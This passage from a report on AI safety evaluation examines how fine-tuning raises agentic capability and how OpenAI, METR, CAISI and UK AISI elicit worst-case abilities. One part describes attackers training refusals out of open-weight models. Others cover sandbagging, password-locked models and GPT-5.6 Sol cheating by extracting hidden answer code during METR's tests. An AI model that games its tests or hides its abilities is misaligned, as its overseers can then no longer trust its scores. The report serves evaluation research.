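Additional general training adds much less. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models for software work. One of these models scored 57.1% on SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens, mostly agent data, and 59.7% after 100 billion. Tripling the data raised its score on the multilingual version more, from 48.6% to 55.9%, but raised its Terminal-Bench score by less than one point.

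NVIDIA also tried adding a training stage before the fine-tuning, using 500 billion tokens of repositories, code changes and some agent runs. Singhal and colleagues found that, after identical fine-tuning, the score on SWE-bench Verified was 64.5% with the extra stage and 60.7% without it. In a larger model, a 280-billion-token version of the stage raised the score from 72.9% to 74.3%. The stage is part of building a model rather than training a finished one. A testing team could not afford nearly that much data, and it should expect a small gain from spending its budget on more general coding runs.

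### Machine-learning research tasks

Few published experiments measure how much agentic fine-tuning improves performance on machine-learning research. The main results come from competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. MLE-Bench Lite consists of 22 past Kaggle competitions. The agent gets the data and a time limit, and it earns a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

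The strongest result is from October. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, started from Qwen3.6-35B, which its developer had released as an agentic coding model. They trained it in three stages and left out any task that overlapped with the tests. The share of competitions with a medal changed as follows, averaged over three evaluations:

| Stage | Medal rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
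| Qwen3.6-35B as released | 37.9% | 5.5 |
| After general coding and tool-use runs | 47.0% | 1.5 |
| After machine-learning and science runs | 62.1% | 1.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 2.6 |

Overall, the model went from about 8 medals to 16. General agent training added 9 points, which chance variation between runs could explain. Training on machine-learning and science tasks added 15 points with only 636 recorded runs, and reinforcement learning added 11.

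The choice of reinforcement learning method made a large difference. Two standard methods, which reward the run as a whole, left the model at 56.1% and 60.6%, no better than before. The method that worked gave a separate reward for the decisions leading up to each experiment, so the model could learn which parts of a long run had helped. If Du and colleagues had tried only the standard methods, they would have reported that reinforcement learning adds nothing to this model.

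The gain does not depend on Du and colleagues' own scaffold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, the trained model won medals in 69.7% of competitions and the original in 42.4%. The training also carried over to work that looks more like research. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, the original model never beat the published result by more than 10%, while the trained one did so on five. This comes from a single evaluation of the ten tasks, so the exact size of the difference means little. Du and colleagues also had each model design a scaffold for a small OpenAI model to use on competition mathematics. The original's scaffold scored 23.3% on problems from other years, and the trained model's scored 43.7%.

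The trained model roughly matched much larger ones, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, but did not beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.3%. Larger models had produced the runs it was trained on, so it may have learned some of this ability from them rather than already having it. The experiment shows that a specialized small model can catch up with larger general ones, but it is unknown whether the same training would raise a leading model's score by anything like 35 points.

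Gains from weaker starting models were smaller. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen3 models on 848 artificial tasks. The tasks' tiny datasets cut the time to run the agent's code from 196 seconds to 14. On the 22 tasks of MLE-Bench Lite, the models' medal rates rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, from 18.2% to 22.7%, and from 13.6% to 27.3%, which are gains of two medals, one medal and three medals.

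A poor choice of training can also hide ability. Zhou and colleagues had the same models imitate 60 runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two smaller models won no more medals than before, and the largest won two more. On a different scaffold and set of competitions, 71.0% of the largest model's submissions were valid before training, 17.7% after imitation, and 83.9% after reinforcement learning. A tester who used imitation and then switched scaffolds would have concluded that fine-tuning makes the model worse.

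Changing the scaffold sometimes improved scores more than training did. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 27.3% in a scaffold called AIDE, while the trained version scored 22.7% in the scaffold Zhou and colleagues used for training. The trained version scored 31.8% in AIDE.

Earlier experiments are often less useful for estimating missed ability than they look. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat much larger prompted models on 8 of 12 Kaggle tasks. But the training used those same 12 tasks, which the researchers had picked because the small model could already produce a valid solution in 128 attempts. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can improve on the tasks it trains on, but not how much it would improve on held-out tasks.

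### Comparing the gains

These results are hard to compare in percentage points, because moving from 2% to 12% is a bigger change than moving from 45% to 55%. The table therefore gives the main results as changes in the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the success rate.

| Starting model | Prior agent training | Test | Before | After | Change in log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
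| GPT-4, raw | None | METR's 195 tasks | 5% | 30% | 2.1 | METR |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Little | Web tasks | 2.4% | 22.4% | 2.5 | Hahm and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Little | SWE-bench Verified | 9.0% | 61.4% | 2.8 | *SWE-TRACE*, *SWE-Master* |
| Kimi K2.5 | Much | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 0.4 | Cursor |
| Kimi K2.5 | Much | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 0.6 | Cursor |
| Kimi K2.5 | Much | CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 1.0 | Cursor |
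| Qwen3.6-35B | Much | MLE-Bench Lite | 37.9% | 72.7% | 1.5 | Du and colleagues |

In these examples, models with little agent training gained more than models that already had a lot, which supports the argument that developers have already done much of this training. But the argument holds mainly for general agent skill. The two largest gains among the already trained models came from training on the kind of work the test measured, and those gains are too large to ignore.

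How this applies to a leading model depends on what its developer has trained it to do. Developers put far more effort into research ability than into self-replication, so assessments without fine-tuning probably miss more of a model's self-replication ability. None of the experiments above measured this difference, and OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss targeted biology and cybersecurity.

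### From a score gain to time horizon

Log-odds also make it possible to turn a score gain into time horizon. Suppose that every task in a test takes people the same time $t$. On the curve that METR fits to each agent's results, the log-odds of success are then $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$, with $h$ as the time horizon and $\beta$ now as the slope per doubling of task length. Subtracting the value before training from the value after removes $t$:

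$$\log_2\frac{h_{\text{after}}}{h_{\text{before}}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

METR's 2024 scores of 30% and 38% correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and −0.49, a difference of 0.36. With an illustrative assumed slope of 0.6 per doubling (equivalent to the 0.86 in the earlier example, which used natural logarithms), that difference is about 0.6 doublings, so the time horizon grows about 1.5 times. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the gain equals about two months of progress.

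The step from 5% to 30% is much larger. The log-odds rise by 2.10, which corresponds to 3.5 doublings of the time horizon, or an 11-fold increase. That is about a year of progress at the current pace.

These figures illustrate the method and are not an estimate for 2026 models, because GPT-4 is too old and METR's tasks varied in difficulty.

The slope matters a good deal, and it can be calculated from the time horizons at 50% and 80% success. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and $\ln 4$, or 1.39, at 80%, so the slope is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between the two horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The ratio is 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, which gives a slope of about 0.56. METR's early 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours and just over one hour, imply a slope below 0.4.

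| Slope per doubling | 30% to 38% | 5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 times, 3 months | 38 times, 19 months |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times, 2 months | 11 times, 13 months |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times, 1.6 months | 6 times, 9 months |

With a low slope, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the same rise in score corresponds to much longer tasks. This makes the conversion least reliable where the gain is biggest. A tester should use the slope fitted to the model being tested and report the result for a range of slopes.

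Even a well-fitted slope can be misleading, because the slope may vary with task length. GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes, and Fithian found that in this range longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A small improvement could therefore lengthen GPT-4's horizon by far more than a factor of 1.5.

Tests that mix short and long tasks need a different calculation. Under the older formula in METR's protocol, $H = 4^S/60$, an average gain of eight points across seven levels of difficulty adds 0.56 to $S$ and multiplies the time horizon by 2.2. An average gain of 25 points multiplies it by 11, the same as in the example above, so the choice of method matters more for the small gain than for the large one. By either method, the small gain is also close to the ordinary error in a single time horizon, though METR notes that this error is somewhat smaller when comparing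 two models.

To make a decision about a threshold, a tester needs to know the factor by which fine-tuning increases the model's time horizon. Converting that factor into months of progress shows roughly how soon a newer model would reach the same level without fine-tuning. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to early 2025, a 1.5-fold gain equalled about four months of progress and an 11-fold gain about two years. Faster progress has since roughly halved both periods, but an assessment that misses the gain still understates the model's time horizon by the same factor.

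## Testing what an attacker with the weights could add

Cursor and NVIDIA train models to make them more useful, so their results show only indirectly how much an attacker could gain. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure that gain directly. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter model, its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, both dangerous fields. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Their study is the most detailed public one of its kind, but they did not train the model for self-replication or AI research.

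### The attacker and the training

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. Those figures are of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who retrains the model first. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could build one would not need OpenAI's weights, so publishing them would not increase the danger that person poses.

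Money alone would not distinguish the two kinds of attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker mainly lacks expertise, data and the money for failed runs.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in each field with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers have tools that good, which is an advantage in a test meant to estimate the worst case.

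For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. Some were at high-school or college level and others had no rating. The model worked in a command-line environment with hacking tools and a web browser, so this was agentic fine-tuning, though in a narrow field. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They also tested the model in five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes more steps.

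Solutions to many of these challenges are online, so the researchers had o3 search for websites hosting them. They blocked those sites and any page that contained a challenge's answer, and they saw no cheating.

### A small gain in cybersecurity

The training raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

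Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of raising the score. They had gpt-oss reword successful runs by a forerunner of o3 to suit it better, then trained it to imitate them. They also let the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None of this added more than four points. Repeated attempts would eventually help, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would probably give away an intruder on a live network. Someone automating AI research on their own machines doesn't face that risk and can retry as often as the budget allows, provided a good result is easy to recognize.

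In biology, the same approach worked much better. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After training, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the tasks. Even after training, 74% of the time the model did not try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

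The model's remaining failures in cybersecurity were mostly failures of general agency. It misjudged how long a command could run, made errors in its tool calls, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on cybersecurity challenges changed little.

That explanation is plausible, and it fits the small gains that other developers get from adding more general agent data to a well-trained model. But it leaves open whether training aimed at the failures would have worked, because the researchers did not train gpt-oss specifically to manage its time or to persist on long tasks. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple.

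The scoring could also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. With a success probability of $p$ on each attempt, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^{12}$$

A model that solves a challenge 30% of the time already scores 98.6% on this measure, so training that raised its reliability to 80% would barely change the score. If an agent had to complete ten such steps in a row without retrying, the same improvement would raise its chance of success from almost zero to 11%. An autonomy assessment should therefore also report single-attempt success before and after training.

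### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks. They said that the model was not close to "High" and that further training was unlikely to improve these agentic abilities substantially.

Distance from the threshold does not explain why OpenAI treated self-improvement differently from cybersecurity, because by Wallace and colleagues' own account, existing leading models were well below "High" in both. OpenAI explains in the model card that it trained the model only in the categories where it saw a plausible chance of reaching "High" this way. It may have had good reason to think cybersecurity was closer to "High", but it published no figures that would let an outsider compare the two distances.

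OpenAI did test gpt-oss's capability for self-improvement, but without giving it extra training. It used SWE-bench Verified, a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, and a test of replicating published AI papers. On the staff code changes, gpt-oss scored only two points below o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and on SWE-bench Verified all the models did about equally well. A modest gain from training could have brought gpt-oss level with o4-mini, but o4-mini was well below the "High" threshold. OpenAI was therefore probably right that gpt-oss could not reach that threshold in August 2025.

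Its other reason, that training would add little, is less well supported. The cybersecurity result supports it, because the failures there were in general agency and training did not fix them. But Du and colleagues later nearly doubled a coding agent's medal rate in machine-learning competitions through training. Training a model to imitate runs by stronger models helped in their experiment but not in OpenAI's.

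One possible explanation is that a model can learn a routine that works in machine-learning competitions, such as running an experiment, reading the score and changing one thing, while a hard hacking challenge may depend on a single insight. The reinforcement learning method may also matter, since Du and colleagues got no improvement from two standard methods. Either way, a poor result in cybersecurity is weak evidence about AI research. OpenAI had the training software and tests it needed to check its prediction directly.

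A developer also can't reuse OpenAI's reasoning for a stronger model. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Less than a year later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 75.3% in US government testing, which used a plain scaffold and tends to produce lower scores than other testers get. Anthropic has since declared its own threshold for automated research met, in the filing that Zinner quotes. Anthropic's threshold differs from OpenAI's, and Anthropic based its declaration partly on models it expected to build, but developers can no longer safely assume that leading models are not close to the threshold. For a model near the threshold, the case for skipping the training depends entirely on the prediction that it would add little, and OpenAI never tested that prediction for self-improvement.

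### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial on o4-mini, and they questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after this review, so the advice could still change them.

METR's account of the review (2025) lists 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers.

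The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the error in a laboratory procedure. The earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so a finding that gpt-oss was below "High" in biology depended heavily on ProtocolQA. METR recommended training gpt-oss on similar material, and OpenAI added procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes. Even then, gpt-oss did not reach the expert baseline. Evaluators of AI research capability could likewise identify the weakness that keeps a model below the threshold and train the model to overcome it. If a model falls short because it abandons long experiments, for example, training it on another thousand short coding tasks is a poor test of what an attacker could achieve.

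OpenAI declined a recommendation to run every test with a stronger scaffold that generates several answers and keeps the best. It had tried this in some tests and expected little improvement in the rest. METR had also urgently asked for clear criteria for "High", but OpenAI did not publish any and answered that it decides holistically. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can see that the trained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close it came to "High".

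By design, the review did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. None of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned self-improvement. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft.

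OpenAI's threat model assumes an attacker who works alone, starting from the weights that OpenAI published. METR notes that this would not cover a biology start-up that retrained the model at much greater expense and then released the new weights for others to build on. The exclusion matters more for autonomy than for biology, because many companies train open-weight models to be better agents and some publish the result, while few have a reason to publish a model trained for dangerous biology. An attacker who wants an autonomous agent can wait for one of these published models and train it further, so a seven-figure budget underestimates the training that attacker can draw on.

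### Marginal and absolute risk

In deciding to release gpt-oss, OpenAI considered both how capable the trained model was and how much the release would add to what people could already do with other open-weight models. The second factor is called marginal risk, as distinct from absolute risk, which is the harm people could do with the model regardless of what else is available.

To estimate the marginal risk in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared their trained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. They lacked the capacity to train every model, so they did not train the other three themselves, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates those models' worst case. To partly address this, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that seems to be DeepSeek R1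 with browsing added.

The direction of the error can be worked out. Let $s^*(N)$ be the best score attackers could reach with the new model and $s^*(R)$ the best they could reach with the strongest rival. The release adds

$$\Delta = s^*(N) - s^*(R)$$

The tester measures a difference $\hat\Delta$ between the two models' scores. If $g_N$ and $g_R$ are the elicitation gaps that remain in those scores, then

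$$\Delta = \hat\Delta + g_N - g_R$$

OpenAI had trained its own model extensively but did no further training on the rival models, so $g_R$ was probably larger than $g_N$. If so, the comparison overstated the marginal risk, so its error was on the cautious side.

The same omission can lead evaluators to underestimate absolute risk. Suppose the new model scores 60 after training and the strongest rival scores 58 as released, so the release appears to add two points. If training would bring the rival to 63, the release adds nothing, but attackers can already reach 63. If the danger threshold is 62, they have passed it, and no assessment has recorded that.

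Marginal risk also depends on timing. SecureBio found the trained gpt-oss somewhat better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working on its assessment, and OpenAI found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss in follow-up comparisons. These new models lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss was no less capable.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump. If the best open model scores 72, the threshold is 100 and each new release adds three points, the tenth release crosses it. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. A developer who relies on marginal risk should therefore also state how far the trained model is from the threshold.

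### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

Other developers had published nothing comparable by late 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after adversarial modification. The documentation for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and the other six did not mention such tests, although their developers may have run some without reporting them.

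Casper and colleagues attribute part of the problem to missing standards. Two recent toolkits test models under a range of modifications, but results vary with the training settings, and researchers have not agreed whether to measure an attack in training steps, computing power or effort. Most of this work concerns safeguards that an attacker would try to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers can undo even the most resistant safeguards within several hundred training steps. But often no safeguard restricts agentic ability. OpenAI designed gpt-oss for agentic work and advertises that users can customize it, so someone who trains it to run long tasks on its own is using it much as OpenAI intended.

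Governments have also tested open-weight models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. In 2025, NIST announced CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Later that year, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

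Four assessments followed in July 2026. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and UK AISI assessed it together with DeepSeek V4 Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two institutes then worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The AI company Thinking Machines assessed its own model, Inkling, and explained its decision to publish the weights in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

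| Model | Assessor | Main subjects | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics | Released weights in a standard scaffold, refusals left in place |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | No elicitation specific to the model |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cybersecurity | The model before its weights were public |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Misuse, weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control | The model itself, plus a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities |

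None of the three government assessments included agentic fine-tuning or tested self-replication or automated AI research. CAISI's software tests come closest to AI research. On a private benchmark that involves rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The gap was much narrower on the public SWE-bench Verified, at 75.3% against 89.6%. Private tests make a better baseline for a fine-tuning experiment because a developer's earlier training is less likely to have covered them.

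Even light elicitation made a difference in CAISI's tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics problems. UK AISI accepts that its setup probably understates what open-weight models can do, though it thinks the gap is slight. OpenAI's small gain in cybersecurity with gpt-oss supports that judgement, although gpt-oss was a much weaker model.

If tests underestimate open models, governments may overestimate how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI found that the best open models trail the closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, and it treats this gap as defenders' preparation time. If training lengthened an open model's time horizon by a factor of 1.5, defenders would have about two months less, assuming cyber abilities grow as fast as METR found for largely software tasks.

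A tester can learn more from the results on simulated networks. One of UK AISI's networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Agentic fine-tuning on long, harmless tasks could help a tester distinguish these explanations. If the trained model got past step 11 without having learned any more about hacking, a lack of agentic ability had probably held it back.

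Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That success suggests reinforcement learning could help this model more than it helped gpt-oss, which never completed a simulated attack unaided. At a 10% success rate, 57% of eight-attempt batches would contain at least one success to reward. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence of how much training would improve an open-weight model that already succeeds occasionally.

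Thinking Machines' testing of Inkling is the closest successor to the gpt-oss study, and the company credits OpenAI with the framework. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions of the model with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate hidden ability in weapons and cybersecurity. For loss of control, it compared Inkling's agentic ability, deception and potential for sabotage with those of leading public models and found Inkling materially below them. The card mentions no version trained for autonomous work.

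The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its benchmark scores support this for agentic work, even without further training. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Inkling's log-odds of success would have to rise by 1.0 to match GLM-5.2. Cursor's large-scale training of Kimi K2.5 produced a gain of only 0.6 on an earlier version of the benchmark, so an attacker would do better to start from GLM-5.2.

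GLM-5.2's worst case therefore matters most, because weaker releases look safe by comparison with it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI trained it before testing, and CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on cybersecurity or safeguards. Thinking Machines could show that Inkling added little to the existing risk, but the size of that risk depended on what attackers could train GLM-5.2 to do.

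## What independent evaluators and government institutes do

CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 without training it first, which is less than some testers have recommended. In 2024, METR advised evaluators to fine-tune models before judging their autonomy, but the access developers gave METR in 2026 allowed little or no fine-tuning. AISI trains models in its own research but discloses little about the results.

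### METR's advice to fine-tune

METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to get the best performance out of a model in a test. They apply to any ability, though METR designed them with autonomy in mind. The evaluator can study failed runs, improve the scaffold and train the model as often as necessary on a development set of tasks, then takes the final score from a separate test set. METR wants that score to reflect what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work. It asks at minimum for the best available scaffold and for basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent.

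METR gives three reasons for measuring more than the model as it stands. First, people may modify it, for instance after the developer publishes the weights, after someone steals them, or from inside the company. Second, even without access to the weights, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, and testers can't easily limit in advance what those users will find. Third, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder.

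Only the first reason strictly requires fine-tuning, and METR accepts that it no longer applies if there are strong guarantees that the weights won't leave the company. The need is less clear for gaming. If a developer has trained a model to fail certain tasks, the model may fail them under every prompt, and further training on similar tasks may be the only way to restore the ability. Developers know whether they have done this to their own models, so the third reason applies only to outside testers, who are also the least likely to have training access.

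The guidelines are not entirely clear about who has to do the basic fine-tuning. METR says that a model ready for testing should reliably follow instructions, use tools in the right format and make a reasonable attempt at its goal, and that it should not be noticeably worse at this than earlier generations. By 2026, leading models could do all of this when their developers supplied them, so a tester could argue that the developer has already done the minimum METR asks for. METR's experiment with GPT-4 supports this reading, since OpenAI's post-training accounted for most of the improvement.

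But METR also wrote that evaluators should ideally do as much elicitation as possible. The minimum elicitation shows whether the model is a competent agent, but not how much better a determined person could make it at self-replication or AI research.

METR does not expect evaluators to fix every weakness by training. They can instead sort failures by how easy they are to fix, and count a run as a success if only a trivial problem spoiled it. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score.

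Evaluators who fine-tune could also use two checks that METR suggests. One is to try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the tester knows the ability is there, the trial shows whether the procedure can recover it. The other is to compare scores on the development and test sets. A much higher development score may mean that the evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. In that case, METR recommends also testing a less specialized version, in case the extra tuning has lowered the test score.

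METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the different types of failure behave as it expected. A better reason to fine-tune than METR's recommendations is the later evidence that some models improve a great deal when trained on the kind of task in the test.

### What METR could do with GPT-5.6 Sol

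In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, probably lacked the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk.

METR's list of what it received includes neither the weights nor a fine-tuning service, so METR had no way to find out how far training could raise the score. METR does not mention any fine-tuning and almost certainly did none. Its access did cover much of the rest of the 2024 advice. A version without guardrails deals with refusals, and the Codex guide helps with a problem METR raised in 2024, when it expected developers to have much better agents than its own. Raw reasoning gives a tester some chance of noticing a model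 that fails on purpose.

In this case, fine-tuning was not the largest source of uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
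| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The better scaffolding in METR's GPT-4 experiment would lengthen a time horizon by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, which would be too small to detect within this spread. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

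Fine-tuning could reduce this problem or make it worse. If a tester trained the model on honest runs, the model might be able to do some of the long tasks without cheating, and the tester would get usable data on them. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check could instead make the model better at cheating, because a run that fools the check earns the same reward as one that does the work. The model's score would then be harder to interpret.

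METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk level, for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That argument is reasonable only while the threshold is far away, because a model can be in line with the trend and still be close enough to the threshold for training to take it across.

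METR focused more on what the model could do than on what it was inclined to do, because it thinks that limited capability does more to prevent a catastrophic loss of control with current models. This makes thorough elicitation more important, because the main reassurance is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such a loss of control.

### METR's other evaluations

In September, METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR conducted the assessment over ten business days of API access. It used five tasks, including a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to reason about.

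The lack of fine-tuning matters little for the first question if Anthropic's researchers use the same model that METR tested. The question about past progress depends more on the company's records than on any test of the finished model. Even with full access, ten business days would be a short time to collect trajectories, train a model and test it again.

METR called the evaluation preliminary and said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the findings of external testing as consistent with the company's own determination on AI research, that the model remained far from substituting for its scientists and engineers. Given METR's caveat, the findings can be consistent with that determination without independently confirming that the model is below the threshold.

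METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is closer to an autonomy assessment. METR had earlier found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself. It judged the new model to be a low-risk incremental improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and no risk-relevant changes to its architecture, training incentives or options for action.

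This argument covers what OpenAI was likely to do next, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who trains the model to replicate, because such training changes the incentives that METR had assumed would stay roughly the same. Anyone who relies on this kind of finding should therefore check whether the people they are concerned about would continue the developer's training or replace it with their own.

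Lack of access does not explain every case in which METR tested a model without training it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models whose weights anyone could download, so METR could have fine-tuned them without permission, though it would have needed money and staff. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. Free tokens let METR run a company's own models but don't provide the hardware needed to train another company's.

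Evaluators' arrangements with developers are changing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, which could in principle let testers examine internal model versions that aren't available through any API. The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), are more about the speed of research across the company than the limits of one model.

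### What AISI recommends and what it does

AISI has two relevant bodies of work, from different teams. One is a protocol for elicitation experiments, which its Science of Evaluations team drew up over two months to make results easier to reproduce and compare. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* names five kinds of technique:

- prompts that encourage planning or breaking a task into parts
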